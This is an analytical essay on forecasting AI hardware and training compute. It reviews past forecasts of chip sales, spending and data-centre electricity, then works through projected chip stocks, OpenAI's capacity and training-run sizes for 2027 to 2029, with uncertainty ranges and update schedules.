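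Part of the problem was that OpenAI based its trend on only about 15 models, and the most recent ones were unusual. AlphaGo Master, an earlier Go program from January 2017, had used 22 times as much compute as anything before it. A trend line that ends on such models will be too steep if other developers don't start using similar amounts of compute. The doubling time was 5.7 months across 93 models released between 2012 and early 2022, and nearly 11 months for the largest models alone, counted from late 2015.

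The underlying reason was cost. If compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year, spending must grow about eightfold a year for compute to grow 11.5-fold a year. A hypothetical developer that started with a $10 million run would need to spend about $45 billion on a single run four years later. By 2021, a run on the old trend would have needed roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, and would have cost an estimated $0.2–1.5 billion. No company was willing to pay that much at the time.

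Aschenbrenner's trend was easier to sustain. For compute to grow 3.2-fold a year, spending has to grow only 2.3-fold, and AI companies' revenue was rising faster than that. A useful test before extending any compute trend is to calculate the spending it implies and identify who would pay for it.

### Revenue, spending and company guidance

Forecasters have generally underestimated AI companies' revenue. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI found that the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion.

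The miss therefore came from two errors of similar size. Forecasters started from a revenue figure that was too low by a factor of 1.36, and they expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold when it grew about 4.8-fold. They already expected rapid AI progress, and half of them predicted that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2030. The survey had no question on training compute.

AI 2027 did better, forecasting that the leading company's annualised revenue would be $18 billion at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project puts OpenAI's actual figure at about $20 billion.

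Forecasts of data-centre spending for 2026 also look too low. Dean forecast $600 billion worldwide and Aschenbrenner $500 billion, but Epoch AI expects an annual rate approaching $1 trillion. Dean expected $600 billion to pay for 25 million H100e, or $24,000 each, but if 29 million are sold in 2026 and spending reaches $1 trillion, the cost will be about $34,000 each. This comparison is rough because some of the money pays for buildings that will hold later chips.

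Dean's two errors therefore partly cancelled. If he had used the true level of spending but kept his price, he would have predicted about 42 million new H100e for 2026, further from the likely result than the 25 million he did predict. Correcting one factor can make a forecast worse if another factor has an error in the opposite direction.

Companies' own spending guidance has also been too low. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend $320 billion in 2025, up from $226 billion in 2024, according to announcements Dean collected. Epoch AI reports that capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies grew about 70% in 2025. At that rate, these four would have spent about $384 billion, a fifth more than they planned.

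Nvidia's sales show the same pattern over shorter periods. In May 2023 it told investors to expect revenue of about $11 billion in the next quarter, and it reported $13.5 billion. In each quarter of its 2025 fiscal year, revenue was 5–9% above its guidance. Companies have a reason to set cautious targets, since investors tend to react badly when they miss them. A forecaster should therefore expect companies to spend more than they announce, even though their data centres tend to open late.

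### Data centre electricity

A group of older forecasts overestimated data centre electricity use. World use doubled between 2000 and 2005, and extending that growth implied another doubling by 2010. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey later estimated that it rose by only 56%, and by 36% in the United States. The main reason was that companies installed fewer servers than expected, because the 2008 financial crisis reduced orders and virtualisation, which lets one server do the work of several, reduced the number they needed.

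Efficiency mattered more in the next decade. In 2020, Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* that the computing work done by the world's data centres grew 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by about 6%. Computing work grew 26% a year, but the energy used per unit of work fell by about 20% a year. A forecast that scaled electricity use in line with computing work would have overestimated electricity use in 2018 about sixfold.

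The energy efficiency of AI hardware is improving even faster than that of those servers did. Computing power per watt at the largest sites has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which cuts the energy needed per unit of computing power by 29% a year. But total AI computing power is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, far faster than ordinary data centre work did, so AI's electricity use is growing by a factor of about 1.8 a year (2.5 / 1.4). It would stay flat only if computing power per watt also grew by a factor of 2.5 a year.

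Some of the earlier savings are also hard to repeat. Companies moved work from small server rooms, where cooling and other overheads could double electricity use, to large data centres with much less overhead. A hyperscaler's site now uses about 1.2 times as much power as its IT equipment, so eliminating the remaining overhead would save only 17%. US data centres used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, roughly twice their share in 2010, so the flat period had already ended.

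The precedent is still a good reason not to hold watts per chip or per unit of work constant, but a forecaster can't use it to predict which way the error will go. The forecasters of the 2000s and 2010s overestimated electricity use, while Dean underestimated it because he assumed AI sites were more efficient than they were.

### Which links the forecasters got right

The forecasts were most accurate for physical hardware. Dean's forecast of the world chip total and Aschenbrenner's forecast for the largest site were both within about 10% of later estimates. Forecasting one company's share was harder, as the xAI forecast showed, and forecasting the fraction of a company's chips that goes into one training run was harder still. The forecasts also got prices and electricity use per chip wrong, but this had little effect on Dean's chip total because he didn't use either to calculate it.

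At least one forecast of algorithmic progress can be checked over a longer period. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when AI might transform the economy, partly by estimating future spending, compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. Her figures for spending and compute per dollar were fairly close, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and later estimates are nearer to threefold a year. Over five years, the first rate gives a 3.7-fold gain and the second a 243-fold gain, so her assumption was too low by a factor of about 65.

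The cases are too few to calculate a typical error for each link, and the world total has been tested for only one complete year. The cases are also far from independent. Dean and Aschenbrenner made their forecasts during the same investment boom, when almost any forecast of steady rapid growth would have done well. If chip production had stalled in 2025, both forecasts would have failed.

Forecasting would have been harder at the start of the AI boom. A forecaster who extended the previous year's growth would have missed most of the 2023 increase in Nvidia's AI-related sales, which rose more than fourfold. The recent record therefore shows that hardware forecasts work while growth is steady, but gives little evidence about how well they predict changes in that growth.

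Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 should be more informative than his first. He expects 100 million H100e, while extending the 2.5-fold sales trend gives about 123 million and extending the older 3.3-fold trend gives about 173 million. These figures differ enough that even an imperfect count should show whether limits on packaging and memory slowed growth as he expected.

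## A worked forecast for one, two and three years

According to Epoch AI, chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The forecast below starts from that total and projects to the end of 2027, 2028 and 2029. It illustrates the method, and several inputs are judgements. Readers who disagree with one can change it and redo the arithmetic.

### From chip sales to a training run

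Each year's world stock is the previous year's stock plus new sales, so the forecast needs sales for 2026 and a growth factor for each later year.

| | Low | Middle | High | Basis for the middle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in 2026 | 24 million H100e | 29 million | 36 million | Quarterly sales growing 2.5-fold a year |
| Growth in sales, 2027 | 1.8× | 2.2× | 2.5× | Nvidia's revenue forecast, allowing for higher prices |
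| Growth in sales, 2028 | 1.3× | 1.7× | 1.9× | Packaging plans, with Dean's discount for difficulty |
| Growth in sales, 2029 | 1.0× | 1.4× | 1.6× | Judgement that spending growth will slow |

In the middle case, 2026 sales bring the stock to 49 million H100e, and another 64 million in 2027 bring it to 113 million. The figure for the starting year may be slightly low. Nvidia reported that data centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 110% higher than a year earlier. If each dollar also bought 30% more computing power, Nvidia's sales measured in H100e grew about 2.7-fold.

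The leading developer in this example is OpenAI. At the end of each year, about 30% of that year's chips are not yet running, which corresponds to a one-quarter installation lag. OpenAI uses 15% of those that are, about the share it is likely to have at the end of 2026. For the end of 2027:

$$(113 - 0.3 \times 64)\ \text{million} \times 0.15 \approx 14\ \text{million H100e}$$

The training run lasts six months and uses 8% of OpenAI's year-end capacity, at 30% utilisation and 16-bit speed. GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 chips were about 10% of OpenAI's likely capacity midway through that run, and capacity keeps growing until the end of the year, hence the lower figure. The result is:

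$$14\ \text{million} \times 0.08 \times 10^{15} \times 0.3 \times 1.58 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 5.3 \times 10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is close to the 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP that OpenAI could get from six months on the 400,000 GPUs planned for its next models.

The next table gives low, middle and high values. Roughly one outcome in ten should fall below the low value, and roughly one in ten above the high value.

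| End of year | World stock (million H100e) | OpenAI's capacity (million H100e) | Large training run (10^27 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 87 / 113 / 146 | 9 / 14 / 23 | 2 / 5 / 12 |
| 2028 | 143 / 221 / 317 | 15 / 28 / 53 | 4 / 11 / 30 |
| 2029 | 200 / 373 / 591 | 23 / 49 / 104 | 6 / 19 / 61 |

### How much is already settled

Nvidia's purchase commitments roughly show how far ahead the industry has made its decisions. The $203 billion due in fiscal 2028 (nearly the same as calendar 2027) would support almost all the sales Nvidia forecasts for that year. Tom's Hardware reports that the commitments fall to $92 billion the following year and $26 billion after that. At the margins Nvidia expects, the $92 billion would support about $335 billion of sales, or roughly a third of 2028 revenue if revenue grows 30% that year. The $26 billion would support less than a tenth of 2029 revenue. Nvidia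 will sign more contracts, so the falling commitments don't imply falling sales.

The main uncertainty for the end of 2027 is when chips and buildings will be ready. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed five sites with large additions due between 1 October 2027 and 1 January 2028.

| Site | Capacity due to be added |
|---|---|
| Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million H100e |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 2.5 million |
| Goodnight (Google) | 1.75 million |
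| Stargate UAE (OpenAI) | 1.75 million |
| Crusoe Abilene Expansion (Microsoft) | 0.8 million |

Together, the five sites come to about 10.5 million H100e, or 11% of the chips running worldwide in the middle case. If all five opened three months late, chip sales would be unchanged, but the total operating at year-end would be about a tenth lower. The delay at the UAE site alone would reduce OpenAI's capacity by an eighth. Most of the sites would still open in early 2028, so the delay would be a poor reason to lower the forecast for the end of 2028.

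The 2028 figures depend more on packaging, memory and contracts. Epoch AI found that packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than processors, limited AI chip production in 2025. Contracts will affect which developer gets the output. According to Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026*, Broadcom expects to supply Anthropic with 5 gigawatts of chips in 2027 and another 10 in 2028, and thinks it could supply OpenAI with more than 5 gigawatts of custom chips in Broadcom's 2028 fiscal year.

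If chips delivered in 2028 need half as much power per H100e as the GB200 class, 5 gigawatts would give OpenAI about 12 million H100e. In the middle case, OpenAI gains only 14 million from all suppliers that year, so it would beat the forecast if Broadcom delivered in full and Nvidia's deliveries also continued to grow. Anthropic's 10 gigawatts would be twice as large, which is one reason not to assume that OpenAI's share keeps rising. These plans add up to about 20 gigawatts, probably the same 20 gigawatts that CRN reports Broadcom and its financial partners aim to enable for the two companies by the end of 2028.

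By 2029 the forecast depends mostly on demand, finance and policy. If computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3 a year, the middle case requires AI spending to grow by about 70% in 2027, 30% in 2028 and 8% in 2029. Spending would rise from roughly $1 trillion in 2026 to $1.7 trillion, $2.2 trillion and $2.4 trillion in those three years. The high case would require about $3.5 trillion in 2029, or around 3% of today's world output, which seems possible only if AI revenue grows enormously.

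If spending stayed at its 2026 level for three years, the stock would reach 87 million, 136 million and 200 million H100e, almost exactly the low values. A slump in investment would take the stock below the low case.

Fakti.bg's *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion* notes that investors are already questioning whether companies can sustain this spending. It also describes US export restrictions as a serious factor in China, and Nvidia's revenue guidance excludes data centre chip sales there. While chips are scarce, looser restrictions would mainly change which country gets them. If demand elsewhere weakened, Chinese buyers could keep factories busy, so looser restrictions would raise the world total.

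### Combining the errors

The ranges for OpenAI's capacity and the training run combine several uncertainties. For the end of 2027, suppose the world stock is uncertain by a factor of 1.3 either way, OpenAI's share by 1.5, and its use of chips for one run (the fraction used, the run's length and utilisation combined) by 2. Multiplying these gives 3.9, but the error would be that large only if all three inputs were wrong by the full amount in the same direction.

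If the errors are independent, some will usually offset others. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and independent errors then combine through their squares:

$$\exp\sqrt{(\ln 1.3)^2 + (\ln 1.5)^2 + (\ln 2)^2} \approx 2.3$$

Most of the combined uncertainty comes from the last factor. Narrowing that factor from 2 to 1.5 would reduce the combined factor from 2.3 to 1.9, while knowing the world stock exactly would reduce it only to 2.2. A factor of 2 is much smaller than the error in Dean's forecast for the largest run, which was about eight times too high, but Dean didn't have Astra's chip count to start from.

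For 2028 the three factors are 1.5, 1.6 and 2.25, which combine to 2.8. For 2029 they are 1.7, 1.7 and 2.5, which combine to 3.3. OpenAI's capacity depends only on the first two factors, so its range is narrower. But its high value for 2029 is still hard to believe, because OpenAI would need about 30% of the world's running chips if the world total matches the middle case, or 20% if it matches the high case.

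### Errors with a common cause

One event can change several inputs at once. If demand for AI fell, chip makers would sell fewer chips, OpenAI would have less money to rent them, and it might cut its largest training run. Financial guarantees strengthen this link. Nvidia has provided $105 billion of credit support for a data centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI, so trouble at OpenAI could also weaken its main chip supplier.

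If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5 (0 means unrelated, and 1 means they always move together), the combined factor for 2027 would be 3.1 instead of 2.3. With a correlation of 1, it would be 3.9.

Errors can also offset each other systematically. A memory shortage would reduce the world stock, but developers with signed contracts might get a larger share of it. If stock and share had a correlation of −0.5, the uncertainty in OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2027 would fall from a factor of 1.6 to 1.4.

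A simulation can include such links. It draws a value for each input from an assumed range, runs the calculation, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results form the forecast's 90% interval. Epoch AI uses this method to estimate developers' current capacity. Its model of Anthropic's 2024 capacity, for example, draws spending for 2024 and 2025 with a correlation of 0.5, since an error in one year's reported figure probably affects the other.

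Simulations can also represent lopsided uncertainty, which a single "factor either way" would miss. Epoch AI allows a 10% chance that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads, which is partly why its interval for OpenAI's capacity extends further below the central estimate than above it.

The weakness of simulation is that someone has to choose the correlations, and three years of data are too few to measure them. A few explicit scenarios are easier to argue about. The table compares two scenarios for the end of 2028, using invented inputs.

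| | Middle case | Memory shortage | Fall in demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in sales, 2027 and 2028 | 2.2×, 1.7× | 1.9×, 1.3× | 2.2×, 1.0× |
| World stock | 221 million H100e | 176 million | 177 million |
| OpenAI's share of running chips | 15% | 17% | 11% |
| OpenAI's capacity | 28 million H100e | 26 million | 17 million |
| Fraction used for the run | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Training run | 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP | 9.9 × 10^27 | 4.9 × 10^27 |

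The world stock is nearly the same in both scenarios, but the training run is twice as large in the memory shortage. A forecaster who knew only that the stock was 20% below the middle value couldn't tell which run to expect. Rental prices would help, because they would probably rise in a shortage and fall if demand weakened.

### Comparison with published forecasts

Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 is 100 million H100e, 12% below the middle value here and well inside the range. The Europe 2031 forecast extends further but measures compute in gigawatts. It starts at about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026, with a growth factor that falls from 2.2 to 1.25. Reducing that factor by the same proportion each year gives yearly values that end close to the forecast's total for 2031.

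We convert the middle case to gigawatts by assuming that chips sold in 2026 need 1,190 watts of total site power per H100e and that efficiency improves by a factor of 1.4 each year. The 1,190-watt figure is for GB200-class chips and uses Epoch AI's ratio of site power to chip power.

| End of year | Middle case | Europe 2031, interpolated |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 119 gigawatts | 126 gigawatts |
| 2028 | 185 gigawatts | 209 gigawatts |
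| 2029 | 251 gigawatts | 301 gigawatts |

The difference in 2029 comes mostly from the assumed efficiency gains. If efficiency improved by a factor of 1.3 a year instead, the middle case would need 282 gigawatts. The agreement between the two forecasts is only weak support for either, because both rely on Epoch AI's data and the Europe 2031 forecast also draws on Dean's. The AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast was higher, at 435 gigawatts by 2030.

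Forecasts for training runs differ much more. Extending Epoch AI's trend of 5× yearly growth from Grok 4, released in July 2025, gives 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027, about five times the middle value. Even 4× yearly growth gives 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, which is above the high value. OpenAI could reach the 5× trend by putting about 40% of its year-end capacity into one run, as Dean assumed for Agent-1. Astra's chip count suggests that OpenAI won't do this, but a single run is weak evidence.

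### Updating the forecast

Most of the useful figures come out every quarter in roughly the same order. The dates below are for the quarter that ended in September 2026.

| When | Figure | Reading that would change the middle value |
|---|---|---|
| October | Packaging and memory plans from TSMC and SK Hynix | A 10% cut in packaging plans for 2028 would lower that year's sales by about 10% and the stock by 5% |
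| Late October | Spending plans of the five largest cloud companies | Planned growth well below 70% for 2027 would lower 2028 and 2029 |
| 17 November | Nvidia's revenue and guidance | Revenue well short of about $142 billion in the quarter to April 2027 would lower 2027 |
| 24 November | Epoch AI's update of its chip sales data | A total far from 49 million H100e for the end of 2026 would change every later year |
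| December | Broadcom's AI revenue | A result well away from its $21.7 billion guidance would change the estimate for custom chips |

The $142 billion comes from Nvidia's forecast of 75% growth in fiscal 2028. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter that ends in January 2027, up 12% on the previous quarter, but the quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise only 4%. Adjusted to the usual 13 weeks, the guidance is about $121 billion, and revenue would have to grow about 18% a quarter from there to meet the annual forecast. Nvidia usually beats its guidance, so the slow start isn't yet a reason to lower the middle value, but two quarters in a row below the required path would be.

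The chip count has the largest effect because later years build on it. Suppose Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2026 at 55 million H100e instead of 49 million. Sales that year would have been 35 million, and with the same growth factors the stock would reach 132 million at the end of 2027, 17% above the current middle value. A forecaster should first check whether the extra chips are new sales or a correction to earlier years. If they were all sold before 2026, they would add 6 million to each later total but would not change the sales forecasts.

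A single quarter can also be misleading because customers may take delivery early to avoid a price rise, or wait for the next generation of chips. A reasonable rule is to move the growth factor about halfway towards the new reading, and the rest of the way if the next quarter confirms it.

News about construction and training runs arrives irregularly. New satellite images can change a site's estimated opening date, which should change the forecast of operating capacity but not of chip sales. The most valuable disclosure would be the number of chips in OpenAI's next large run and how long the run used them. If that run took 20% of the company's capacity instead of 10%, every value in the training column would double.
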